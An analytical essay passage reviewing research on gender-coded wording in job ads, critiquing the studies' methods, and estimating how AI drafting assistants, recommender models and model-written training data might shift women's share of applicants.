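Castilla and Rho also ran a randomised experiment with about 2,500 job seekers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. After a survey, participants could click a link to learn more about a part-time job as a research project assistant. Only the roughly 1,500 who clicked saw an ad.

The ad came in three versions. The feminine-coded one used words such as *supportive*, *interpersonal* and *sensitive*, the masculine-coded one used words such as *assertive*, *analytical* and *outspoken*, and the neutral one used neither. The researchers also randomly named the recruiter John or Jennifer, or gave no name. Women were more interested in the job than men overall, but neither the wording nor the recruiter's name significantly changed their probability of applying.

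This experiment is less precise than its size suggests. If half of the 1,500 were women, about 250 women read each version. If roughly half of them applied, the experiment would reliably detect only gaps of about 12 percentage points or more between two versions, and it could easily miss a gap of five points. MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior* describes the effects as too small to matter much in practice. I think that conclusion rests mostly on the application records, which are much more precise.

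The choice of job also matters, because a part-time research assistant is not a stereotypically male job, and someone working online through Mechanical Turk has little reason to picture an office full of men. If masculine-coded words put women off by making them doubt that they would fit in, the words were unlikely to have much effect here. The same experiment with an ad for an engineer might turn out differently, although in Gaucher and colleagues' ratings the effect was about as large for nurses as for engineers.

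### Which words go with more women in India

*Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior* (Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique, 2025) analyses individual words as well as overall scores. It covers 157,888 ads on an Indian job site, with closing dates between July 2018 and February 2020, and the 6.45 million applications they received. The applicants' average age was 24, and most had a degree. Men outnumbered women by almost two to one.

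About 8 percent of the ads openly asked for a man or a woman. Chaturvedi and colleagues used those ads to learn which words employers associate with each sex, and sorted the words into groups. Among the ads that stated no preference, they then compared those for the same occupation in the same Indian state, adjusting for the education and experience required. The table gives results from *Words Matter* (2022), an earlier version of the paper that uses the same data.

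| One standard deviation more of these words | Change in women's share of applicants (points) |
|---|---|
| Hard skills linked to women (*makeup*, *ledger*) | +0.4 |
| Soft skills linked to women (*coordinate*, *counsel*) | +0.2 |
| Personality or appearance words linked to women (*polite*, *pleasant*) | +0.1, not significant |
| Personality or appearance words linked to men (*energetic*, *passionate*) | −0.1, not significant |
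| Inflexible hours and travel (*night*, *relocate*) | −0.6 |

The personality words, which are the closest to gender-coded wording, had no detectable link with who applied. The estimates are precise enough that a change of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also estimated a separate figure for each word, including words that employers did not associate with either sex. The female share of applicants was about 10 percentage points lower for ads containing *night* and about 5 points lower for those containing *travel*. Among personality words, the pattern often contradicted the stereotype. The female share was about 3 to 4 points higher for ads with *determination*, *initiative* and *proactive*. It was about 2 to 3 points lower for ads with *punctual*, *smile* and *pleasant*, even though employers tended to use these words when they wanted to hire a woman.

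The figures for single words are rough. Chaturvedi and colleagues interpret each figure as the effect of a word appearing in an ad, but their model gives a word more weight when it is repeated or rare, so one mention in a long ad may be associated with a smaller change. With so many words, some will look important by chance. *Pleasant* may be associated with fewer women because of the jobs it describes, and Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest testing such words in experiments.

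The words *night* and *travel* are easier to explain because they describe requirements of the job. Ads with more words about inflexible hours and travel offered about 1.8 percent higher pay per standard deviation, but a smaller share of their applicants were women. Some women presumably can't work at night or don't feel safe travelling home afterwards. Removing the word *night* from the ad wouldn't help them, because the job would still require night work.

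### Open requests for men or women

Employers who openly ask for a man or a woman get a very different response. Kuhn, Shen and Zhang's *Gender-Targeted Job Ads in the Recruitment Process* compares ads on a Chinese job board from the same firm for the same job title, with and without such a request. Chaturvedi and colleagues compared Indian ads within the same occupation and state.

| Request in the ad | India: change in women's share of applicants (points) | China: change in women's share of applicants (points) |
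|---|---|---|
| For women | about +15.5 | +25 |
| For men | about −9.5 | −15 |

Women made up about a third of applicants for the average Indian job ad. A request for men cut that share by almost a third, about 16 times the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in words about inflexible hours and travel.

Job seekers have good reason to take an employer's request for men or women seriously. Kuhn and colleagues found that 19 out of 20 people called back for jobs with such requests were of the requested sex. This was mostly because few others applied, but applying to a job that asked for the other sex also cut a woman's chance of a callback by 43 percent and a man's by 24 percent.

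The findings may not apply to every kind of job. Employers in India stated a gender preference less often when the job required more skill, as Kuhn and Shen had earlier found in China.

In spring 2005, Austria's equal treatment ombud began telling employers and newspapers that stating a gender preference in a job ad was illegal. *Gender Preferences in Job Vacancies and Workplace Gender Diversity* (Card, Colella and Lalive, 2025) reports that more than 40 percent of vacancies on the country's largest job board had stated a preference before then, and that fewer than 5 percent did within a year.

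After the campaign, the ads no longer showed which employers would have preferred a man. Card and colleagues therefore used older ads to predict it, and then compared changes over time:

effect = (change in women's share of hires in jobs likely to ask for men) − (change in jobs likely to ask for neither sex)

If women's share rose from 20 to 24 percent in the jobs whose ads were likely to ask for men and from 45 to 46 percent in the others (invented figures), the estimated effect would be 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points. Subtracting the change in the other jobs removes trends that affected all jobs, such as more women looking for work.

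Card and colleagues found that women's share of hires rose in jobs that employers would probably have aimed at men, and men's share rose in jobs that they would probably have aimed at women. They found no effect on firms' survival, employment or average wages. This evidence is valuable because it follows a change in ads through to hiring, which studies of coded wording have hardly done. But the campaign may also have made employers more careful about whom they rejected, so a change in who applied may not explain all of the change in hiring.

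The Austrian employers presumably kept much of their other wording, but the mix of hires still changed. However, CEDA's *Does the wording in a job ad matter for the gender mix*, which presents the Indian results, predicts that a ban on requests for men or women would reduce but not end the separation of male and female applicants, because employers and job seekers would still associate certain jobs with one sex.

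### 28.6 million UK ads

The largest study of wording, *Language in job advertisements and the reproduction of labor force gender and racial segregation* (Hu, Denier and colleagues, 2024), compares ads with the workforce instead of with applicants. It covers 28.6 million UK ads from January 2018 to June 2023. The researchers combined 21 industries with nine broad occupations to form 189 groups, such as managers in education or skilled tradespeople in construction. A government survey of 782,189 workers gave the percentage of women in each group.

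Each ad received six scores from 0 to 100, based on word embeddings and lists of words. The score for psychological cues is the closest to a measure of gender-coded wording, because it includes the 2011 list of masculine-coded and feminine-coded words, plus many others. The score for work-family cues runs from terms such as *weekend* and *overtime* to those such as *part-time* and *parental leave*. Each point on these scales is a hundredth of the range of scores, not a rank, although the researchers call it a percentile.

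They estimated effects in both directions:

| Type of wording (higher scores are more feminine or more inclusive) | Effect of one more point on women's share of the workforce (percentage points) | Effect of one more percentage point of women on the score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit references (*she*, *he*) | −0.074 | −0.056 |
| Psychological cues | −0.260 | +0.283 |
| Work roles (*communication*, *lifting*) | −0.096 | +0.197 |
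| Work-family cues | +0.313 | +0.084 |
| Diversity policy (*Equality Act*) | +0.102, not significant | −0.043, not significant |
| Inclusive culture (*supportive*) | +0.072 | +0.165 |

According to the estimates in the middle column, making psychological cues ten points more feminine would lower women's share of the workforce by 2.6 percentage points. No laboratory or field experiment suggests that feminine-coded wording deters women nearly that much. Taken at face value, the estimates would mean that employers should write family-friendly ads but avoid feminine-coded words.

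### How an instrumental variable works

A simple comparison of ads and workforces can't show whether one affects the other, or in which direction. Ads for care workers may be full of words like *caring* because most care workers are women, or those words may help to attract women. Hu and colleagues used instrumental variables to try to separate these two effects.

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that changes the wording of ads but can affect the workforce only through that wording. A coin toss would be ideal, for the same reason that random assignment works in a field experiment. If a job site tossed a coin for each ad and made the wording more feminine after every head, researchers could calculate:

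effect of wording = (difference in women's share between heads and tails) ÷ (difference in wording score between heads and tails)

If the heads had two points more women and wording scores ten points higher, each point of wording would add 0.2 points of women.

Hu and colleagues had no random assignment, so they used the number of words in each ad as an instrument for its wording scores, along with the square of that number to allow for a curved relationship. Longer ads contain more coded words of every kind, which makes length a strong predictor of the scores. They argue that length affects the makeup of the workforce only through the scores.

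### Why an ad's length is a poor instrument

Longer ads could attract more or fewer women for many reasons other than tone. A longer ad may come from a large employer with a human resources department, describe a professional job with many requirements, or say more about pay, hours and benefits. In the marketplace Wiles and Horton studied, longer ads attracted more applicants before AI drafting was introduced. At Uber, removing superfluous requirements increased applications.

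Hu and colleagues reply that length has almost no correlation with women's share of the workforce (0.063, where 1 would be a perfect match), so it must be close to random. But that small correlation is the source of all six estimates in the middle column. They analysed each type of wording separately and used length as the instrument every time, so each estimate is roughly the same number divided by a different one:

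estimated effect = (difference in women's share per 100 extra words) ÷ (difference in wording score per 100 extra words)

The correlation implies that, on average, an ad with 100 extra words comes from a group with about 0.6 points more women. Suppose those extra words lower the score for psychological cues by 2.3 points and raise the score for work-family cues by 1.9. The estimates would then be 0.6 ÷ −2.3 = −0.26 and 0.6 ÷ 1.9 = 0.32, almost exactly the published figures. The opposite signs would show only that longer ads use more masculine-coded words and more family-friendly terms, not that women dislike the former and like the latter.

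The published p-values fit this explanation. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Six separate effects would normally have quite different p-values, but these range only from 0.026 to 0.052, as they would if one weak relationship lay behind all six.

The results also undermine the assumption behind them. If longer ads bring in women by mentioning parental leave, then length affects the workforce through something other than psychological cues and isn't a valid instrument for them. The same objection applies to every other row. Some words also affect two scores at once. *Dynamic*, *vibrant* and *fun* count as masculine, which lowers the score for psychological cues, and they raise the score for inclusive culture. Supposedly, women's share falls as the first score rises and grows as the second rises, so adding *dynamic*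 to an ad would attract women for both reasons.

Hu and colleagues ran a standard test of their instruments, comparing the estimate based on word count with the one based on its square. The two estimates agreed, but this offers little reassurance because both depend on length and can be wrong in the same way if length is a flawed instrument.

Other details weaken the estimates further:

- The outcome is a single percentage for each group, covering everyone who worked in it from 2018 to 2023. Most of those people probably got their jobs before the ads appeared, and an ad from 2023 can't have affected who worked there in 2018.
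- After an adjustment for running several tests, none of the estimates in the middle column is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The adjusted values are 0.06 or 0.07.
- The effect of family-friendly terms was 0.269 points lower in 2021–2023 than in 2018–2020, a drop almost as large as the overall estimate.

The finding on family-friendly terms is still plausible, because the Indian records are consistent with it. But *part-time* describes the job itself, and women in Britain are more likely than men to work part-time. Employers who want more female applicants may therefore have to offer part-time work, since adding the term to an ad for a full-time job would mislead people.

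### The effect of the workforce on wording

The estimates in the last column are more believable. To measure how the workforce affects wording, Hu and colleagues mostly used the makeup of each industry and occupation in 2001–2002 as the instrument. An occupation that had many women in those years usually has many now, and few employers would reuse an ad from 20 years ago. For psychological cues, they replaced the occupation's past share of women with its past share of migrants, which is a less obvious choice.

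By this estimate, a group with 80 percent women would score about 17 points higher on psychological cues than a group with 20 percent women. This difference is about three-quarters of the typical spread among ads. It fits social role theory, which holds that employers describe the people they already see doing the job.

This instrument rules out reverse causation, since today's ads can't have changed the workforce of 2001, but the work itself could still affect the wording. Nursing was mostly female in 2001, and ads for nurses mention care today because nurses care for patients. The wording might be the same if half of all nurses were men. The estimate therefore probably mixes how employers picture the worker with what the job requires.

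### Why laboratory results look stronger

The laboratory experiments and the application records may disagree less than they seem to, because the test ads were so extreme. If Castilla and Rho's score is a share of words, as one of MIT Sloan's accounts suggests, then a standard deviation of 0.005 is about one coded word in a 250-word ad. The two versions of Gaucher and colleagues' test ads would then be about 30 standard deviations apart. At 0.3 percent per standard deviation, the ratio of women to men among applicants would be about 9 percent higher for the feminine-coded version. In a pool of 40 women and 60 men, that would raise the female share to about 42 percent. Gendered wording could therefore have a real effect that is visible between two exaggerated ads but negligible between two ordinary ones.

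Real ads also give readers much more information. The average UK ad in Hu and colleagues' data had 448 words, about five times as many as a typical test ad in the Canadian experiments. Job seekers can weigh the salary, the hours and the commute, and Castilla points out that they can also read employees' reviews of the company on sites such as Glassdoor. A student rating a short invented ad has little to judge except its tone. A reader who dislikes the word *determined* may still apply if the salary is good and the office is nearby.

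The difference could also come from confounding, in which something else about the jobs affects both the wording and who applies. Confounding can hide an effect as well as create one. Suppose engineering firms that struggle to recruit women add words like *supportive* to their ads. Feminine-coded wording would then appear in ads that attract few women, and it would look useless in the records even if it helped. Hu and colleagues found signs that employers compensate in this way with words like *she*, which were more common where women were scarce than where the sexes were more balanced. They found no clear sign of this for psychological cues, so compensation probably doesn't explain why coded words matter so little in the records.

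An experiment could separate the other two explanations. Researchers could show job seekers the original test ads with and without a salary, working hours and a location, and vary the number of coded words from two to twenty. If adding these details narrowed the gap in women's ratings, competing information would be part of the explanation. If the gap narrowed mainly when there were fewer coded words, the extreme wording of the test ads would explain more.

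## Whether mass adoption could narrow applicant pools

No study has measured how the spread of AI-drafted ads affects who applies, so any estimate has to combine separate findings about drafts, employers and readers. Switching every ad to an AI draft would lower women's share of applicants by about one percentage point under assumptions that favour a large effect, and by less than a tenth of a point based on the evidence from application records. The effect of software that reads ads is harder to assess, because small differences in its scores could decide who sees a job or gets an interview.

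### A rough estimate

The effect of AI drafts is the product of three numbers:

change in women's share = (share of ads that models draft) × (change in wording per ad) × (readers' response per unit of wording)

An ad counts as model-drafted here only if the employer publishes it with the model's wording largely intact. All three numbers are assumptions.

Liang and colleagues estimated that 3 to 4 percent of LinkedIn job ads were AI-drafted in October 2023. The current share is unknown, so the table below also uses 50 and 100 percent.

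The working assumption here is that each AI draft has one more masculine-coded word per 250 words than the ad it replaces. No audit has measured this difference properly, but one extra word per ad could produce a gap in labels as wide as the one Yanni found in Vienna.

In Castilla and Rho's records, women's share of applicants barely varied with an ad's wording. In a pool of 40 women and 60 men, a difference of one standard deviation in wording, or roughly one coded word in a 250-word ad, was associated with a difference of 0.07 percentage points in women's share.

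The large response comes from the investment firm that He and Kang studied. Its rewritten ad was less masculine by a net three words per 250, and women's share of applicants may have risen by four percentage points. On the generous assumption that the rise was real and the rewrite caused all of it, each word of that change raised women's share by 1.3 points, almost 20 times the near-zero figure.

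| Share of ads that models draft (%) | Change in women's share, large response (points) | Change in women's share, near-zero response (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.003 |
| 50 | −0.65 | −0.035 |
| 100 | −1.3 | −0.07 |

In a pool of 40 women and 60 men, the largest effect in the table is about two fewer women. If drafts had three extra masculine-coded words instead of one, women's share would fall by 3.9 percentage points with the large response and 0.21 points with the near-zero one. By the same estimate, drafts with fewer masculine-coded words than employers' own ads would raise women's share.

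The table covers only a general shift in wording, but models might also shift wording by occupation. Suppose they added an average of half a masculine-coded word per ad for mostly male jobs and removed the same amount from ads for mostly female jobs. With the large response, the gap in women's share between the two groups would widen by 1.3 percentage points, while the average share would stay the same.

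### When every ad changes at once

The table probably overstates the effect of changing all ads equally. Both response figures come from job seekers who could choose among differently worded ads. If every ad gains a masculine-coded word, the wording doesn't make any job look worse than the others, and most women still need a job. Women's share of all applications would fall only if women applied for fewer jobs or men applied for more. The spillovers in the Spanish-language experiment fit this reasoning, since gender-fair wording seemed to help an ad only when few similar ads used it.

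But the table would understate the effect of masculine-coded words if that effect builds up over the many ads a job seeker reads, as Gaucher and colleagues suggested. Comparing two engineering ads would not detect this buildup, and nobody has tested for it.

The reasoning about equal changes doesn't apply to a shift by occupation, because ads for engineers would still contrast with ads for nurses.

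### A feedback loop between wording and the workforce

Small effects could add up if the workforce influences the wording of ads and the wording then influences the workforce. The strength of such a loop is its gain:

gain = (change in wording per extra percentage point of women) × (change in women's share per extra point of wording)

Suppose that something outside the loop lowers women's share of an occupation by 10 points. With a gain of 0.5, the resulting change in wording lowers it by another 5 points, the next change by 2.5, and so on. The total approaches 20 points:

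lasting skew = initial skew ÷ (1 − gain)

This formula holds when both effects stay constant and the gain is between −1 and 1. If the gain is negative, each round partly reverses the one before, and the lasting skew is smaller than the initial one.

Hu and colleagues estimated both halves of this loop in their study of 28.6 million UK ads. For psychological cues, the gain is 0.283 × −0.260, or about −0.07, which would shrink an initial skew of 10 points to 9.3. A gain of +0.07 would instead widen it to 10.8 points.

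The same calculation gives even weaker loops for the other types of wording. The table leaves out statements of diversity policy because neither half of that loop was statistically significant.

| Type of wording | Gain | Lasting skew from an initial 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological cues | −0.074 | 9.3 |
| Work roles | −0.019 | 9.8 |
| Explicit references (*she*, *he*) | +0.004 | 10.0 |
| Inclusive culture | +0.012 | 10.1 |
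| Work-family cues | +0.026 | 10.3 |

Hu and colleagues drew conclusions from the signs of their estimates without calculating gains. They argue that family-friendly terms and descriptions of an inclusive culture help reproduce segregation, because this wording is more common in ads for mostly female work and attracts more women. They also suggest that psychological cues and work roles may help disrupt segregation. Even if their estimates were right, each of these loops would change a 10-point skew by less than one point.

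### Why the gain is only illustrative

The negative sign for psychological cues may not be meaningful, because it depends on the estimate of −0.260, which uses a poor instrument, the length of an ad. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.505 to −0.016. That interval alone would put the gain anywhere between −0.14 and almost zero.

The other half, 0.283, may be too high for this purpose because it partly reflects the work itself, which would stay the same if the workforce changed.

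Hu and colleagues estimated the effect of the workforce on wording from averages for 189 groups of jobs, but the effect of wording on the workforce from individual ads. Multiplying the two estimates assumes that a one-point difference in wording means the same thing in both. The formula also doesn't account for how long one round of the loop takes, which could be years because new hires replace a workforce gradually.

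A better estimate would keep the 0.283 and replace the −0.260 with the responses from the first calculation. This requires two more assumptions: that a typical difference in wording between ads means the same on both scales, and that a change in applicants leads to an equal change in the workforce. A typical difference is about 23 points on the scale that Hu and colleagues used, so the large response of 1.3 points becomes 0.057 per point of wording:

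gain = 0.283 × 0.057 = 0.016

An initial skew of 10 points would then grow to about 10.2. With the near-zero response, the gain is about 0.001, so the skew barely changes.

The loop would need a gain of 0.5 to double an initial skew. For that, a typical difference in wording would have to move women's share by about 40 percentage points, far more than researchers have found. Even explicit requests for men in Indian and Chinese ads were associated with drops of only 10 to 15 points.

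Drafting assistants could strengthen the loop by making wording follow the workforce more closely. If they doubled the strength of that link from 0.283, the loop's gain with the large response would rise to 0.032, and 10 points would become 10.3. They could also slow the loop, because a model learns from ads that employers wrote years ago, and its wording may still reflect an occupation's old workforce after more women have joined.

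### Models trained on ads that models wrote

Wording could also drift even if no reader responds to it, because developers may train the next model on AI-drafted ads that employers have published online. Ding and colleagues give the same warning about job applications that ChatGPT writes.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far such a process can go. In their model, each round adds some new human-written examples and some model-written ones to the training data, and developers then train a new model on everything collected so far. If a model's output is never more biased than its training data by more than a fixed amount, the total added bias has a limit:

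limit = (most bias that one model adds) ÷ (human-written share of new examples)

Suppose each new model adds at most a quarter of a masculine-coded word per ad. If people write half of the new ads, the total cannot exceed half a word per ad, however many models follow. If people write only a tenth, the limit is 2.5 words. With 2.5 added words and models drafting 90 percent of ads, the first calculation gives a drop in women's share of 2.9 points for the large response and 0.16 points for the near-zero one.

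These are upper limits, and they hold only if human writing doesn't change. In job ads it may change, because employers often copy from ads they have seen. If the people who still write their own ads pick up phrases from AI drafts, their writing will no longer keep the models from drifting.

How much skew each model adds depends partly on how it chooses words. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos that show women in healthcare but not whether they are doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A program that always picks the likelier label will call all of these women nurses and make the next dataset more skewed, while one that picks "nurse" two-thirds of the time will leave the balance unchanged.

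If 60 percent of sales ads asked for someone *driven* and 40 percent for someone *supportive*, a model that always chose the more likely word would write *driven* every time. Chatbots usually choose partly at random, which limits this shift toward the more common word. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments with language models, toxic and repetitive text increased over successive rounds of training, but much less when the models chose words partly at random than when they searched for the most likely text.

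In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written professional biographies. They then had it write new biographies and trained it on those, for five rounds. They measured how much the model's ability to recognise the right profession differed between women's and men's biographies.

| Round | Gap when each new biography continued the opening of a real one | Gap when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones |
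|---|---|---|
| Human-written text only | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general quality clearly declines. The first column supports a rise in bias, but the second column ends almost where it began. By then the model scored 24.6 percent on a general knowledge test, about the same as guessing, and its accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80 to 72 percent. The gap may have closed partly because the model had got worse at the task for everyone.

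When each round restarted from the same model instead of training it further, most of the rise came in the first round or two, and the gap ended at about 18 or 19 either way. That looks more like a one-off increase than a spiral. The experiment was also an extreme case, because the only human-written text after the start was the openings and examples. Job boards will probably still carry many ads that people wrote or edited, and the models that employers use are far larger.

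### How alike model-written text is

Mass adoption could also make ads more alike, whichever gender their wording favors. Wiles and Horton found that AI drafts made ads on an online marketplace more generic, and research on other kinds of writing suggests that the problem is not limited to one model.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended questions. Answers from different models were 71 to 82 percent similar on average, and some shared whole phrases.

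Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such scores mean little without a good comparison. Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, even if they express different ideas. In their tests, answers with different ideas still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, where 1 means identical. They found some similarity beyond this, but noted that the original research had no human-written answers for comparison.

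Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, provide that comparison. They gave 23 models 390 questions in 13 languages and compared the answers with those of about three people per question:

| Two answers to the same question | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

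The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, but the gap in similarity between one model's answers and different people's answers was nearly the same when only the first 500 characters were compared. Answers from different models were also more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages. So ads would probably become more uniform even if employers used several assistants, and more uniform still if they all used one.

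None of these questions was a request for a job ad. The facts an employer supplies add variety that a general question lacks, so the gap could be smaller for ads.

### Less sorting and less information

If ads for engineers and nurses had the same tone, it could no longer steer women and men towards different occupations. In the Canadian ads that Gaucher and colleagues scored, ads for mostly male jobs were more masculine than ads for mostly female ones by a net 0.9 words per 250. Removing that difference would narrow the gap in women's share of applicants by at most about 1.2 points with the large response and 0.06 points with the near-zero one. Readers would still see the job titles, and the share of women differs by more than 90 points between occupations such as plumber and administrative assistant.

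Even that small benefit requires ads for different occupations to become alike, but models may instead produce nearly identical ads for the same occupation while keeping occupations distinct. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) compared cover letters rather than ads. For each model tested, letters for the same job had an average similarity of 0.68 to 0.78, while letters for different jobs scored 0.46 to 0.54.

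If ads follow the same pattern, every engineering firm might ask for an "analytical problem-solver" and every care home for a "compassionate team member". Wording would differ between occupations at least as much as before, but no longer between employers within an occupation. A woman looking for an engineering firm with a supportive culture could not find it from the tone of its ad.

Job seekers also lose practical information when drafts are generic. For example, one software company may need someone to work fixed evening shifts while another lets staff choose their hours. If both managers type only "software developer, three years' experience", a model may give them almost the same ad, and someone who can't work evenings can't tell which job would suit them. In India, words about inflexible hours predicted women's applications better than personality words did, so leaving out the hours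 could affect who applies more than the choice between *determined* and *committed*.

How this affects the balance of men and women is unclear. Some women might assume the hours are bad and not apply, while others might apply for jobs they would have avoided had they known the hours. Generic drafts don't seem to shrink the pool overall, since ads in Wiles and Horton's experiment drew slightly more applications when employers had access to AI drafts. The more likely problem is a larger pool with more people who don't suit the job.

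Employers can avoid much of this loss by giving the model more facts about the job. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied, but in a job ad the variety has to come from true details. Asking for a more original ad would change only the style.

### Ads that machines read

Gendered wording could affect applicants even if no person responds to it, because job boards and employers also use models to match people with jobs. The best example is the recruiter test by Kitahara and Yamaguchi in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They had a model draft 40 ads, half in agentic language and half in communal language, and edited them by hand. Six small models then rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a man or a woman.

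| Average recommendation | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic ads | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Communal ads | 7.53 | 7.11 |

The models rated men a slightly better fit for the agentic ads, by 0.13 points, and women a better fit for the communal ads, by 0.42 points. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the result as a penalty for women in agentic ads. But the study had no neutral ads, so the result could equally be a bonus for women in communal ones.

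The ads differed in the jobs they described as well as in tone. Agentic ads had titles such as "Regional Director", while communal ones had titles such as "Patient Care Coordinator". Removing the titles only reduced the difference in women's scores from 0.82 points to 0.69. That rules out the titles as the main cause, but the ads still described different work, such as sales strategy or patient care. A cleaner test would change a few coded words in an otherwise identical ad.

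The prompt also gave the models only the candidate's sex and the fact that the person was looking for a new job. A full résumé would give a model a better basis for recommending a job, and sex would probably matter less. Only three of the six models showed a significant difference for women when tested individually, and all six were far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

The effect on a pool would depend on how a job board used the scores. If it showed each ad to people in proportion to their scores, a group that would otherwise be 40 percent women would be 39.5 percent women for the agentic ads and 41.4 percent for the communal ones. If it showed each person only the ten jobs with the highest scores, small differences could have a much larger effect, because the person would never see the job in eleventh place. This would limit which jobs people see, as the old sex-segregated newspaper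 columns did, more than it would discourage them from applying.

*Who Gets the Callback?* suggests that the choice of model could matter more than the wording of the ad. For each Indian job ad in the study, several models had to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral, chose the woman 1.4 percent of the time, while Google's Gemma chose her 87.3 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 came closest to an even split, choosing the woman 41 percent of the time.

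Wording still played a part, with Llama 3.1 more likely to choose the woman if an ad mentioned communication or helping others, and the man if it mentioned money, power or technology. These words also describe the work, so tone alone doesn't explain their link with the model's choices.

The study then adjusted each model so that it chose women half of the time overall. Between 21 and 38 percent of the women chosen would still have had to switch occupations to match the men's distribution across jobs. A model can therefore choose women and men equally often overall and still sort them into different jobs.

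Other research finds that models tend to favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews several audits, including one of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models favoured female candidates. The paper suggests the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on the gendered wording of the job description.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It followed models through the further training developers give them after they learn to predict text. This training made the models more likely, across occupations, to assume a person was a woman, but the stereotypes from the earlier stage persisted. So a model could favour women on average and still favour them much more for care work than for engineering.

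### Applications that ChatGPT writes

Applicants may also use a model to write their applications, and an ad's gendered wording can then carry over into the application the employer reads. Ding and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an application for each of more than 33,000 LinkedIn ads in April 2024. They scored each ad and its application for four types of wording, with positive scores meaning more masculine.

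The slope in this table, calculated from their published figures, is the average difference in the application's score when the ad's score is one point higher.

| Type of wording | Correlation between ad and application | Slope | Average score, ads | Average score, applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological cues | 0.64 | 0.49 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Work roles | 0.71 | 0.48 | 3.19 | 3.02 |
| Work-family cues | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
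| Explicit references | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT both reproduces and amplifies the bias in job ads. The correlations support the first claim, since more masculine ads led to more masculine applications. But the slopes are all well below one, so the applications differed less than the ads did. For psychological cues, about half of the difference remained.

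The claim of amplification is based on the averages, which became more masculine for three of the four types of wording. For psychological cues, the shift was only about a tenth of the typical spread among ads. ChatGPT may not be the cause either. An application has to promote the candidate, so people writing without ChatGPT may also sound more confident in their applications than employers do in their ads. Ding and colleagues had no human-written applications for comparison.

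Their results don't show whether women would lose from such applications. If women and men both use ChatGPT, their applications may sound more alike than if they had written them themselves, and a recruiter who favours assertive writing would have less reason to prefer the men. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* reports that AI evaluators prefer some models' writing regardless of how good the candidate is, so the advantage could shift to applicants who use those models. That would change the balance between women and men only if they used different models or used them at different rates.

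## Whether drafting assistants should default to neutral wording

Masculine-coded drafts would probably lower women's share of applicants only slightly, but a drafting assistant still has to use some wording. An employer requesting a sales manager ad seldom says whether the candidate should be *driven* or *supportive*. If the assistant's builder gives no instruction either, the wording depends on the model's training.

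In Wiles and Horton's marketplace experiment, most employers who took a draft published it unedited. When an employer has no view on wording, applicants therefore usually read the assistant's default.

### Four designs

Suppose an employer types "sales manager, monthly targets". The builder could choose any of these designs:

| Design | What the employer gets |
|---|---|
| Typical wording | "We want a driven, competitive sales manager", with no comment |
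| Silent neutral wording | "We want a sales manager who can meet monthly targets", with no comment |
| Announced neutral wording | The same neutral text, plus a note that the draft avoids gender-coded words and an offer to change the tone |
| Flagging | The typical text with *driven* and *competitive* highlighted and some alternatives to choose from |

Typical wording takes the least effort, and the marketplace used this design in its experiment. However, Yanni's audit of GPT-4 suggests that a model without instructions may not write like a typical employer. A builder would have to audit the drafts whether the goal was typical or neutral wording.

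Flagging leaves the most to the employer. Gender Decoder works roughly this way, scoring a finished ad and leaving the editing to its author. But flagging still makes typical wording the default, because an employer who ignores the flags publishes the typical text.

The advice is often poor. The German tools that Mihaljević and colleagues compared often disagreed about the same ad. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) cites research on general writing tools with similar problems. Microsoft's inclusive-language checker missed common slurs against LGBTQIA+ people, while Grammarly flagged *cripple*, which disabled people have reclaimed. The paper also notes that people can resist or stop paying attention when they consider an explanation unwarranted, as they might if a tool flagged *analyst* in an ad for an analyst.

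### Arguments for a neutral default

The simplest argument for defaulting to neutral wording is that it has little downside and might help. Gorny and colleagues make this case for gender-fair German job titles, which they call virtually costless. In the field experiment, men's applications didn't fall, although the hiring experts they surveyed widely expected such titles to put men off. That fear may explain why more employers don't use them.

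Removing coded words from the body of an ad can do more harm than adding three characters to a title, because readers may lose information about the job. A builder can avoid most of this loss by applying the neutral default only to personality words that the model would otherwise make up. If the employer never asked for someone *driven*, readers lose no information about the job when the assistant leaves the word out.

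Another argument is that copying past ads is also a choice. Liu and colleagues hold that people reinforce a stereotype each time they describe a woman as warm and a man as decisive, even if only out of habit. On this view, a builder who reproduces typical wording helps keep the habit going.

A sceptic could argue that past ads reflect the judgment of thousands of employers, whereas neutral wording reflects a list that a few psychologists compiled. That is a good reason not to enforce the list mechanically, but a weaker defence of typical wording, because those employers were describing jobs they knew and had no knowledge of the one the assistant is describing.

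### Objections and replies

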